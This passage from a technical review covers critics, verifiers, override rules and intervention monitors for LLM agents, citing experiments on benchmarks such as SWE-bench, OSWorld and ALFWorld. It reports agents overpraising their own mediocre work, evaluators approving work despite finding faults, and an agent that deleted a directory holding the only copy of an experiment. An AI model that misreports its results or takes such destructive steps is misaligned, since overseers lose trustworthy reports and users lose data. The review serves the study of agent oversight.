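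A rule that keeps sending the agent back needs an exit for tasks the agent can't complete. Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, built such an exit into a critic for a robot that fetches and carries objects. The robot's language model sometimes explained how it would do a task and then stopped without moving. The critic reads the user's request and the log of actions, sensor states and results. If the model has only described the task, the critic can prompt the robot to continue.

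Under its instructions, the critic should also let the robot stop and report the cause if it has made a reasonable attempt and is stuck, or can't go on without the user's consent. Repeated attempts at a blocked movement could damage the robot or its surroundings. In one test, the user pressed the emergency stop because the arm was about to hit the table, and the robot correctly waited. Lima and colleagues did not compare runs with and without the critic, so its effect is unknown.

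### Acceptance by unanimity

When no measurement or test exists, a developer can ask several models and accept only what all of them approve. Suppose that *n* verifiers make independent errors, each returns a usable verdict with probability *u*, and each wrongly rejects a correct result with probability *f*. If the harness treats a missing verdict as a rejection, the chance that a correct result gets through is

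[u(1 − f)]ⁿ

With *u* = 0.95, *f* = 0.1 and three verifiers, this is about 0.63, compared with 0.86 for one verifier. But if each verifier approves 20 percent of the wrong results it judges, one verifier lets through 19 percent of all wrong results, while three let through under 1 percent. Real verifiers share some errors, so the protection would be weaker.

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searches for proofs of an open problem about error-correcting codes. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed every attempt presented as a complete proof, and the system accepted an attempt only if all three approved. Twelve attempts reached this stage, and the system accepted none.

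Claude's reviews failed for technical reasons in ten of the twelve cases. Eight contained no answer that the harness could parse, and two were routine connection errors. The harness recorded all ten as "not approved", the same result it would record for a mathematical objection, so the proof could not be accepted in those cases, however good it was. The operators saw nothing unusual because the runs finished normally.

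The fault probably changed none of the twelve outcomes. The other two verifiers always returned a verdict, and GPT never approved anything, so the attempts would have failed even if the harness had ignored Claude's missing reviews. But the fault would have kept a correct proof from being accepted. A harness should record a missing verdict as missing, retry the verifier, and alert someone if it still gets no answer.

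Requiring unanimity also helped. Three times, Gemini approved a claimed solution to the open problem and GPT rejected it. With Gemini as the only verifier, the system would have announced all three. No expert has examined them, so it isn't certain that GPT was right, though Xu and colleagues report no progress on the problem.

Rejected work also shaped later attempts in a way the designers had not intended. After each attempt, a program extracted statements from the proof and its reviews and stored them in a library for future attempts. Of the 93 statements it added, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. One reviewer had corrected a faulty calculation by pointing out that the equation gave 4/9, not 5/8. The program stored this as a separate result, with no sign for later attempts that it came from an argument the reviewer was refuting.

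Nearly 12 percent of the library's answers to later queries cited at least one such statement. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether this did any harm. The easiest remedy is to leave reviews out of the library, but labeling each statement with its origin would preserve more of the reviews' useful content.

### Separate evaluators in long coding runs

Laboratories have moved towards separate evaluators as their agents have worked for longer. According to Park and Choi's summary, Anthropic's 2025 advice for agents that work over many sessions was to keep progress notes and a list marking each program feature as passing or failing. Each new session then starts from that list rather than from the agent's impression of how the last session went.

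By 2026, Anthropic had added a separate agent to judge the work. *Harness design for long-running application development* explains that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when it is mediocre. A planner turns a short request into a full specification, a generator writes the program in stages, and an evaluator decides whether each stage passes. Before writing code for a stage, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, then negotiates with the evaluator until they agree. The agreement for the level editor in a program for making video games had 27 criteria.

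The evaluator then opens the running program in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It grades the stage on several criteria, each with a minimum score. If any score is too low, the stage fails and the generator gets the list of faults. This evaluator can gather its own evidence, while the one behind Claude Code's goal command has to rely on the conversation.

The first versions of the evaluator found real problems, then concluded they were minor and approved the work. The engineer spent several rounds reading its logs and rewriting its instructions before its grades seemed reasonable, and it still missed bugs in the less obvious features. Giving the critic a separate context makes strictness possible but doesn't by itself make the model strict.

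The comparison between the full system and a single agent covers one request for a game maker. The single agent produced a game that didn't respond to the controls, while the full system produced one that was rough but playable. The full system cost more than 20 times as much. It also had the planner, whose plan included many more features, so the better result can't be credited to the evaluator alone.

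When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the engineer dropped the stages and ran the evaluator only at the end of a build. One build, a music program, took about four hours and $124. The evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button captured no sound. On parts that Opus 4.6 could already build reliably, the evaluator only added cost. Both models are now out of date, so the tasks that justify such an evaluator have probably become fewer or changed again.

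In related experiments on web design, the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. Any loop that returns the latest draft by default can lose a better earlier version. A harness would avoid this by storing every version and letting someone choose.

Anthropic also offers a separate grader to outside developers. According to *Define outcomes*, the developer writes a rubric, and the grader, working in its own context, checks each criterion and sends its explanation back to the agent. Vague criteria produce noisy grades, so the page recommends specific ones such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values". *Claude Managed Agents* reports that, in Anthropic's internal tests on producing structured files, the product improved success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. That gain is for the whole product, not the grader alone.

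Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes runs with hundreds of agents at the company behind the code editor Cursor. In one run, the agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Planners create tasks and workers carry them out. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts afresh so that agents don't stay fixed on one approach.

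An earlier version also had an agent that controlled quality and resolved conflicts between the workers' changes. Lin's team removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented, and the workers could already handle the conflicts themselves. The team kept the judge, although some agents still run for far too long.

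## Letting the critic choose or replace the action

A critic that only accepts or rejects work still depends on the actor to produce something worth accepting. A harness can instead let the critic decide which action runs. Shi and colleagues' harness did this with a fixed rule that replaced a forbidden price with the minimum price. A language model can supply the replacement where no such rule exists, but it can also replace a good action with a bad one.

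Three designs give the critic increasing power:

- Selection: the actor produces several candidate actions or finished attempts, and the harness uses the one that the critic ranks highest.
- Replacement below a threshold: the critic scores the actor's action and names an alternative, which the harness runs if the score is too low.
- Full override: the harness always runs what the critic recommends.

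In the refund example, a critic that can only choose among the actor's proposals could stop the cancellation only if the actor had also proposed something else, such as explaining the refusal. If all five candidates were cancellations, the critic would have to choose one, and the airline would pay the refund. A critic that can replace the action could refuse the refund even if the actor hadn't proposed that. But it could also refuse a customer who was entitled to a refund, even if the actor would never have done so.

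### Choosing the next action

*Web-Shepherd* (2025) tested selection with 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. At each step, GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions, a critic with 8 billion parameters scored them against a checklist of subgoals, and the harness ran the highest-scoring one. The agent completed 57 tasks this way, compared with 39 without a critic.

The same critic helped less when it only gave feedback and GPT-4o-mini revised its own action. In that setup, the agent completed 46 tasks. The comparison somewhat favours selection, because selection gave the actor five tries at every step, while feedback led to a revision only when an action scored lower than the previous one.

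With GPT-4o as the actor, the agent completed 52 tasks without a critic but only 44 when GPT-4o-mini chose its actions. The 8-billion-parameter critic, which was trained specifically for this job, raised the total to 65. A small critic can therefore improve a strong actor's choices, but a general-purpose model that is only prompted to act as a critic may not.

### Choosing among finished attempts

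Choosing one action at a time can commit the agent to a hard route when an easier one exists. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran the agent through each task ten times and had a judge pick one attempt. The 361 tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark for work in ordinary desktop programs. Ten attempts contain far too many screenshots for a judge to compare, so a model first compared the screenshots from before and after each action and described what had changed. The judge then read the ten accounts side by side.

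*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) also tested selection, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with hidden tests that check whether a patch works. GPT-5.4 nano wrote eight patches for each bug. A critic reviewed each patch five times, and the harness dropped any patch that no review approved. The critic then compared the remaining patches in pairs, and the one with the most wins became the answer. A win counted only if the critic picked the same patch in both orders, to guard against a preference for whichever patch came first.

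*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic mainly on records of developers working with a coding agent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic called Scout on trajectories in which people had marked the first mistake. Scout was tested on software, terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench) and biological data analysis (BixBench). *SWE-Master* (2026) uses a model that simulates running the tests. It picks at random among patches tied for the top score.

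| Source | Tasks | Attempts per task | Random choice (%) | Critic's choice (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | OSWorld, GPT-5 | 10 | 62.6 | 69.9 | 7.3 |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | OSWorld, GPT-5 Mini | 10 | 49.8 | 60.2 | 10.4 |
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 8 | 68.4 | 76.4 | 8.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 148 tasks | 8 | 57.9 | 73.8 | 15.9 |
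| Rahman and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | about 3 | 75.6 | 78.0 | 2.4 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 81.8 | 90.2 | 8.4 |
| Rahman and colleagues | BixBench | 16 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 3.1 |

The largest gain in the table, 15.9 points, is equivalent to about 4.7 points over all 500 tasks (15.9 × 148/500). Wang and colleagues counted only the 148 tasks on which some attempts passed and others failed, since the choice makes no difference on the rest. A critic trained only on benchmark runs chose the right patch in 45.6 percent of those 148 tasks, 12.3 points worse than picking at random.

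Judges do better when they compare attempts than when they score them one at a time. On GPT-5 Mini's ten attempts, a judge that scored each attempt separately reached 50.4 percent, hardly better than chance. Good candidates often get the same score when a judge scores them separately. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues had a critic score eight answers to the same mathematics problem, two or more tied for the top score in 93 percent of cases.

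On the 159 OSWorld tasks where some of GPT-5's attempts succeeded and others failed, the comparing judge picked a successful attempt 78.4 percent of the time. People then rechecked the apparent mistakes and found that many of the chosen attempts had done the task, which raised the figure to 92.8 percent. They did not recheck the apparent successes, so the rechecking could only raise the figure. In four of the twelve remaining mistakes, the agent had done the work correctly with a short program and then overwritten it by clicking. The clicking produced a longer account of visible changes, which the judge preferred.

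Selection assumes that the harness can discard the attempts it doesn't choose. Unlike a critic that intervenes midway, a critic that selects reads each attempt only after it ends, when any damage has already happened. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The run still counted as solved. If the agent had worked in a separate copy of the computer, discarding that copy would have undone the loss. But copies of a computer may still share an email account or a shopping cart, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out. An airline's agent also can't refund the same booking eight times to compare the attempts.

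### The ceiling on selection

A critic that selects can never do better than the best candidate. Let p_random be the success rate of a random pick, p_selected that of the critic's pick, and p_best the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. The critic then captures this share of the available gain:

(p_selected − p_random) / (p_best − p_random)

For the eight patches by GPT-5.4 nano, p_best was 79.0 percent, so the critic captured (76.4 − 68.4)/(79.0 − 68.4), or about 75 percent, of the possible gain. (Sunkaraneni and colleagues give 78.3 percent because their baseline is a separate single run that scored 67.0.) On 89 percent of the tasks the system still failed, none of the eight patches worked. Using sixteen patches instead of eight raised p_best only to 79.2 percent. Improving the critic would therefore add little here, though a better actor might add a lot.

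More varied attempts make it more likely that at least one succeeds, but they can make it harder for the judge to pick a successful one. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues took one attempt from each of four models, at least one attempt succeeded on 80.5 percent of tasks, but the judge picked a successful attempt on only 68.4 percent. With two attempts each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, those figures were 79.1 and 71.6 percent.

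The share of the available gain that a critic captures also varies a lot with the actor. Using a simpler version of their method, Sunkaraneni and colleagues captured 69 percent of it for GPT-5.4 nano but only 27 percent for Gemma-4-31B. For Gemma, a program that picked the patch most similar to the others solved 62.6 percent of tasks, compared with 61.0 percent for the judge. Gemma's first attempts solved 61.8 percent and a random pick only 56.0 percent, which is odd because independent attempts at the same task should do about equally well.

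Repeating a comparison should help if the critic is even slightly better than chance. Suppose it picks the better of two candidates with probability 1/2 + σ each time, and its votes are independent. The chance that the majority of *r* votes picks the worse one is then at most

exp(−2rσ²)

A critic that is right 60 percent of the time would be right at least 95 percent of the time after 151 votes. In practice, going from three votes per pair to fifteen changed the solve rate from 76.2 to 75.9 percent, probably because the critic is consistently wrong about certain pairs and further votes only repeat the mistake.

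Giving the critic new information helped more. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues let it read the software repository as well as the patches, the solve rate on the same set of Qwen3.6-27B patches rose from 67.0 to 69.6 percent.

Selection by comparison lowered success from 80.5 to 73.0 percent in a writing task that required certain concepts to appear, because the critic's preferences didn't match the requirement. Selection raised success from 59.5 to 99.0 percent in a block-stacking puzzle, but a program that checked each plan did equally well and used less than a sixth of the tokens.

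### Replacing an action below a confidence threshold

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Cave*, let a critic put its own action in place of the actor's. The agent explores a small grid of rooms in search of gold. Some rooms contain pits or a monster, and the only warnings are a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the monster. Each step works like this:

1. The actor reads what it has sensed so far, guesses where the dangers are and proposes a move.
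2. The critic reads the same observations and gives the move a score between 0 and 1. It also suggests an alternative if it can find a better one.
3. If the score is above 0.7, the harness runs the actor's move. If the score is below 0.7, it runs the critic's alternative.

With a low threshold, the critic would replace only the moves it strongly opposes. It would replace more as the threshold rises, and almost all of them at 1.

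With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, the agent found the gold in 76 of 150 runs, compared with 66 without the critic. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the critic about doubled both the tokens used and the waiting time. Li and colleagues tested only one threshold, 0.7, so their results don't show whether it is a good choice.

A simple calculation shows what the right threshold depends on. Suppose the score *s* is accurate, meaning that it equals the probability that the actor's move is right, and that the critic's alternatives are right with probability *m*. Replacing the move then changes the chance of a right move by

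m − s

so the best threshold is *m*. A threshold of 0.7 suits a critic whose alternatives are right 70 percent of the time. If they are right only half the time, replacing a move that scored 0.65 lowers the chance of a right move by 15 points. The critic in LLM-Cave scores the actor's move but not its own alternative, so the harness can't compare the two. A harness could also hand a doubtful step to a stronger model, which would raise *m* at a higher price.

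Wang and colleagues' harness generated up to eight attempts, one at a time, and accepted the first finished attempt that the critic scored above 0.5. They report a gain of 17.7 points over random choice, with only 1.35 attempts on average. However, the gain is hard to attribute to the critic's judgement, because every critic they tested gained at least 12.8 points this way, including three that did worse than random when they chose among all eight attempts.

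### When the recommendation always stands

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured what happens when a critic can overrule the actor without conditions. The experiment applied two rules to the same reviews. Under broad override, the critic's recommendation became the final decision whenever the harness could parse it. Under the evidence gate, the recommendation took effect only if the critic's record showed that the actor's proposal broke a binding rule and that the replacement did not. A program checked the figures in the record against the task data. This gate restrains the critic, unlike PolicyGuard's gate, which restrains the actor.

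Each of the 96 spatial tasks listed seven policies and seven invented people with preferred positions. A policy was permitted only if it lay close enough to one protected person's preferred position. The best policy was the permitted one with the smallest total weighted distance from everyone. Ali gave the critic three proposals for each task: the best policy, one that broke the rule, and one that was permitted but inferior. The critics were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

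Broad override replaced 85 of the 96 best proposals with worse ones, for both models. The evidence gate kept all 96, which its rule guarantees because no valid record can show a violation in a permitted proposal. For the same reason, the gate can never improve a permitted but inferior proposal. The experiment therefore measures how much these two effects matter, and both depend on the critic.

These critics were very poor at the spatial tasks. Qwen recommended the best policy in 23 of its 288 reviews and Mistral in 24, or about 8 percent, while picking at random from seven policies would be right about 14 percent of the time. In an earlier version with only one permitted policy per task, Qwen turned eight of 96 correct proposals into wrong ones, and Mistral five. The 85 therefore measures what broad override does with a bad critic, not a typical rate of harm.

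A second set of 96 tasks used seven portfolios of public projects. The best portfolio was the one with the most public benefit among those that stayed within a budget and reached enough people in a protected group. The table gives the share of final decisions under the gate that were the best available, minus the same share under broad override.

| Tasks | Critic | Proposal was best (points) | Proposal broke a rule (points) | Proposal was permitted but inferior (points) |
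|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

On the portfolio tasks, with broad override, Mistral turned 84 of 96 inferior proposals into the best portfolio, and Qwen turned 49. The gate prevented all of these improvements. When a proposal broke a rule, the gate blocked almost no repairs that would have reached the best option, because the critics could nearly always supply valid evidence for them.

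### Weighing the two rules

Which rule does better depends on what the actor tends to propose. Let π_C, π_V and π_U be the shares of its proposals that are correct, in violation, and permitted but inferior, and let each δ be the gate's advantage for that kind of proposal, as in the table. The overall advantage of the gate is

Δ = π_C δ_C + π_V δ_V + π_U δ_U

When Qwen wrote its own proposals for the 96 spatial tasks, eight were the best policy, 14 broke the rule and 74 were permitted but inferior. Using Qwen's spatial figures from the table,

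Δ = (8/96)(88.5) + (14/96)(0.0) + (74/96)(−2.1) ≈ 7.4 + 0 − 1.6 = 5.8 points

in favour of the gate. Ali also applied both rules to these proposals directly and found an advantage of 6.3 points. Mistral's proposals split 4, 3 and 89, for which the sum gives about −2.1 points, and the direct test gave the same. These are small differences, of six tasks and two tasks.

The gate is more useful when the actor is usually right. For permitted proposals on the portfolio tasks, it does better overall only if more than 46 percent are already the best option with Qwen as critic, or more than 68 percent with Mistral. This calculation counts every failure to choose the best option equally, although a forbidden refund may cost an airline much more than a clumsy but permitted answer. The gate did raise the share of portfolio decisions that obeyed the rules, by 28.5 percentage points with Qwen and 4.2 with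 Mistral, when there were equal numbers of the three kinds of proposal.

### Letting the critic leave things alone

Perhaps broad override replaced so many good proposals with worse ones because the critic was always asked for a recommendation. It could repeat the actor's choice, but the response format didn't prompt it to do so. Ali therefore reran 48 of the spatial tasks and had the critic state whether to retain, replace or escalate the proposal. Under broad override, the decision now changed only if the critic explicitly chose "replace".

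| Outcome under broad override (of 48 each) | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Best proposals kept | 48 | 0 |
| Rule-breaking proposals replaced with permitted ones | 27 | 47 |
| Inferior proposals replaced with the best one | 0 | 30 |
| Inferior proposals replaced with rule-breaking ones | 0 | 5 |

Neither model escalated. Qwen became so cautious that it explicitly retained 19 of the 48 violations. Mistral replaced all of the best proposals, three of them with policies that broke the rule. The evidence gate would have prevented all of Mistral's damage to permitted proposals, but it would also have blocked Mistral's 30 improvements. An option to leave the proposal alone therefore can't replace a limit on the critic's power unless a developer has tested how that particular critic uses the option.

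Ali suggests letting the critic act alone on violations that a program can confirm and sending any other change to a vote or a human. Nobody has tested this design in this setting. The evidence for the gate itself is also narrow, because both models are small, the same model wrote and reviewed the natural proposals, and every decision was a choice from a table of seven options with a known best answer.

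An evidence gate would let the critic stop the gold member's cancellation by citing the booking date, the fare class and the empty insurance field, because a program can look up all three. If she had booked 20 hours ago and the critic misread the date, the lookup would expose the mistake and she would get her refund. But a program can't settle a dispute over whether her insurance covered a change of plans, so the gate would leave the actor's decision in place there, even if the critic was right.

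## When an intervention helps more than it harms

An intervention is any change made to a running trajectory because of a critique or warning. Ali's critics spoiled good proposals because broad override let them replace anything, but much weaker interventions can also do this. A developer therefore needs a way to weigh the runs an intervention saves against the runs it ruins.

### Recovery and disruption

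Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare two runs of each task, one by the agent alone and one with a critic that can intervene. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone. The recovery rate *r* is the share of those failures that succeed with intervention. The disruption rate *d* is the share of the agent's successes that fail with it. The intervention adds p·r to the success rate and removes (1 − p)·d, so the change has the same form as in Lee's rule for challenged answers:

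Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when p·r is larger than d − p·d. Adding p·d to both sides and dividing by r + d gives the condition

p > d/(r + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. If recovery and disruption are equally likely, the agent has to fail more than half its tasks for intervention to help more than it harms. For an agent that fails only one task in ten, *r* has to be more than nine times *d*.

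Vasudev and colleagues tried this in a pilot with 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of a home. The agent ran on Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, and had *p* = 0.89, *r* = 0.12 and *d* = 0.56:

d/(r + d) = 0.56/0.68 ≈ 0.82

Δ = 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

The failure rate of 89 percent is above the threshold of about 82 percent, and the expected gain is about 4.5 points. The measured gain was 4.7 points, and the difference is due to rounding. The intervention ruined more than half of the agent's successes but still produced a net gain, because the agent had more than eight failures for every success.

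These estimates are rough. The reported rates are consistent with 150 runs, of which only 16 succeeded without intervention. Intervention disrupted nine of those 16. A recovery rate of 7 percent instead of 12 would have eliminated the gain.

The same model shows the opposite result on HotPotQA, a set of questions that take several facts to answer. In one run of 100 questions, it answered 58 correctly without intervention. Intervention recovered seven of the 42 failures but disrupted 11 of the 58 successes, a net loss of four. The disruption rate was only 19 percent, a third of the pilot's, but there were many more successes to disrupt.

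Published recovery rates don't always measure *r*. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that corrects a coding agent during everyday use, and reports a recovery rate of 90.9 percent for runs with one intervention. A run counted as recovered if a language model judged that the same misbehaviour didn't return. The figure includes runs that would have recovered anyway and leaves out any that the intervention spoiled.

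### An accurate critic that did harm

Vasudev and colleagues' main experiments used a critic with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. On the question-answering tasks used to measure it, the critic had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. This means it had a 94% chance of assigning a higher risk to a randomly chosen step from a failing run than to one from a successful run, compared with 50% for guessing.

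When the critic put the chance of failure above 60 percent, the harness did one of two things:

- Rollback: the harness undid the last action and let the agent try again.
- Appended warning: the action stood, and the harness added a message that the critic predicted failure and that the agent should reconsider.

Rollback has more control authority, because the agent can't keep the action by ignoring the critic, although it can propose the same action again. Vasudev and colleagues ran both interventions with the critic's raw scores and with scores adjusted to be less overconfident. The table gives the better of the two versions, averaged over three runs. GAIA is a set of tasks for general assistants that involve web searches and other tools.

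| Benchmark | Model | No intervention (%) | Rollback (%) | Warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 51.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 36.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 27.8 | 31.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
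| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

On GAIA, even the best version of the intervention lowered MiniMax's performance by 30 points. Only ALFWorld showed any gains, the largest being 2.8 points for Qwen with the warning. That gain is statistically significant (*p* = 0.014) but close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect.

More authority did not reliably bring better results. Rollback beat the warning in 13 of the 18 direct comparisons, but on HotPotQA and GAIA this only meant that it usually did less damage. On ALFWorld, where intervention could help, each won three of six comparisons, and the largest gain came from the warning. (One passage credits rollback with 4.7 points on the full set of ALFWorld tasks, but that is the pilot's figure. The full results give 2.1.)

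Every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues traced occurred on a task the agent had solved within its first two steps when working alone. One task was to name the star of the series *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer immediately, but the critic intervened and the agent began to search. The critic intervened again because of the search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3 to 46.1 percent.

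Better timing or wording didn't solve the problem. On HotPotQA, Qwen answered 51 percent of questions correctly with the critic's rollbacks and 49 percent with equally frequent rollbacks at random steps, so the critic's accuracy made little difference. Allowing rollbacks only after the fifth step gave 53 percent, still below the 57 percent Qwen reached alone. On ALFWorld, the same delay turned rollback's small gain into a loss. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation tailored to the situation raised Qwen's score from 49.7 to 54.0 percent but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7 to 24.7 percent.

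### What perfect prediction would add

If the critic never intervened in a run that would have succeeded, *d* would be zero and the gain would reach its ceiling, *p·r*. Vasudev and colleagues estimate this ceiling for HotPotQA at 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. It is low because the agents recovered only 11 to 18 percent of their failures, and a perfect forecast doesn't make them better at using the intervention.

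For comparison, Vasudev and colleagues calculated how much a perfect judge would gain by choosing between two finished runs of each task: 11.0 points for Qwen and MiniMax and 6.7 for GLM. They therefore recommend selection over intervention when disruption is more likely than recovery. However, when only one of the two runs had succeeded, their actual critic picked it in seven of 11 cases for GLM and only two of eight for Qwen.

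The break-even formula is simple accounting, so it always gives the right answer when *r* and *d* come from the runs it is applied to. The useful test is whether a pilot predicts later runs. The ALFWorld pilot did, since intervention also helped on the full set, though by less. The per-model rates that Vasudev and colleagues give across HotPotQA and GAIA are less trustworthy. They report 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM, which would mean a clear gain, but none of GLM's success rates on those benchmarks rose.

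### Mistakes that agents fix on their own

A critic can be right about a mistake and still interrupt an agent that was about to fix it. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs where nobody intervened. The agents corrected 54.8 percent of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8 percent on web tasks. Half of these corrections took at most two steps on the desktop and three on the web, although a few took dozens. In one run, the agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed its mistake at the next step and later reopened the airline's page.

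On tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64.4 percent of its own errors, compared with 43.8 percent for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If this trend continues, a critic will have fewer failures to recover, and more of its correct objections will concern mistakes the model would have fixed anyway.

Duan and colleagues also trained a program to predict, when an error occurred, whether the agent would fix it. The program identified 59 to 75 percent of the lasting errors, depending on the model. They didn't test any interventions, so their results don't show that waiting gives better outcomes. Waiting also suits only errors that the agent can still undo, and it can't undo the gold member's refund.

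### Equal risk, different decisions

Even a failure that would certainly last may not be worth an intervention, because the intervention may not help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the value of an intervention *i* at a point *h* in a run as

τ(h) = Q_i(h) − Q_continue(h)

where each *Q* is the expected result of that choice, after costs. The probability of failure describes only the second term. Two runs can have the same 80 percent risk of failure, with one easy to rescue and the other already lost.

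Zhang and colleagues measured both terms by replaying ALFWorld runs to the same point and trying three options: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Handing over was the best choice in 46 percent of cases where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, and quitting was best in 48 percent. Adjusting the risk scores to match real failure rates can't separate these cases, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

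Changing what the predictor learns helped far more. Zhang and colleagues kept the predictor's inputs and model type the same, but trained it on the results of handing over control instead of on whether the agent failed. This cut the average shortfall from the best available choice by about four-fifths.

A live test then used 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model. A controller that reacted to failure risk handed over 48 percent of the tasks, and 37 percent of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the results of handovers handed over 35 percent, and 45 percent of all tasks succeeded. When every task was handed over, only 40 percent succeeded, so more help from a stronger model isn't always better. The second controller also read more information about each run, so the live test doesn't show that the change in training produced the whole gain. On mathematics and general questions,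 where the intervention was the same model checking its own answer, the gains were small.

### Finding the step where help works

Zhang and colleagues compared options at selected points. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, published in October 2026, Li and colleagues went further and intervened at every step except the last. They used 1,864 trajectories by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on ALFWorld, a simulated online shop called WebShop, and AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate simulated apps. At each step they replayed the run, inserted one message and let the agent finish, which gave about 82,000 continuations. They tried four kinds of message:

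- Reflection: the agent's own model compares its progress with the goal.
- Critic feedback: a critic checks the work in a copy of the environment, then sends a critique and a corrected action, or nothing if it finds no fault.
- A stronger model's action: a larger model writes the next action, and the message tells the agent to run it unchanged.
- Guidance from memory: an adviser compares the run with a list of mistakes that the agent has made on other tasks and suggests what to do next.

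For each message, Li and colleagues recorded the final score minus the original run's score. A successful run already had the full score, so a message could only leave it unchanged or lower it. On AppWorld, a message at a random step lowered the average score of successful runs by up to 0.14 points out of 1 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of message.

Fourteen measures of the agent's uncertainty, calculated at every step, could together detect failing AppWorld runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But the measures that best detected failing runs were not the ones that best identified the steps where a message helped. The correlation between the measures' rankings on these two tasks was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen.

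One measure is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own step was right. It was among the worst failure detectors for Gemma, and for Qwen it predicted failure in the wrong direction. It was still the most consistent guide to the steps where help worked, but its ranking of the steps in a failed run correlated only weakly with the benefit of guidance from memory, typically at 0.15.

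The best place to intervene was earlier than the step with the mistake. In runs that a message could rescue, messages helped most in the middle, while the first step that a judge marked as wrong came in the last third. Messages at steps judged wrong also helped less than messages at steps judged right. Perhaps the agent had already missed something it needed by the time its mistake became visible.

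### A limit on interference

Li and colleagues used the continuations to train a monitor called Value of Steering, which uses the 14 measures to estimate how much a message at each step would change the final score. The monitor sends guidance from memory, the most reliable of the four messages. During a run, it intervenes at the first step where its estimate reaches a threshold. It can also roll the agent back after the run has finished, to the step with the highest estimate, and have it continue from there with the message.

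The threshold limits how often the monitor interferes with runs that would have succeeded:

1. Take the training runs that succeeded without help.
2. Find the highest estimate that the monitor gives to any step in each run.
3. Choose a budget α, such as 10 percent, and set the threshold so that only this share of the successful runs has a step above it.
4. Repeat this for budgets of 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent, and keep the one that gives the best overall score on the training tasks.

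A run that the monitor leaves alone can't be disrupted, so *d* can't exceed α as long as new runs resemble the training runs. With a budget of 10 percent and the 12 percent recovery rate from Vasudev and colleagues' pilot, the break-even failure rate would be at most 0.10/0.22, or about 45 percent, instead of 82 percent. In practice *r* changes too, because with a stricter threshold the monitor also leaves some failing runs alone. Li and colleagues point out that the budget is an estimate and isn't guaranteed to hold on new tasks.

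| Benchmark | Agent | No intervention | Intervention during the run | Rollback after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Gemma | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| AppWorld | Qwen | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 74.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 52.5 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop | Gemma | 66.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| WebShop | Qwen | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

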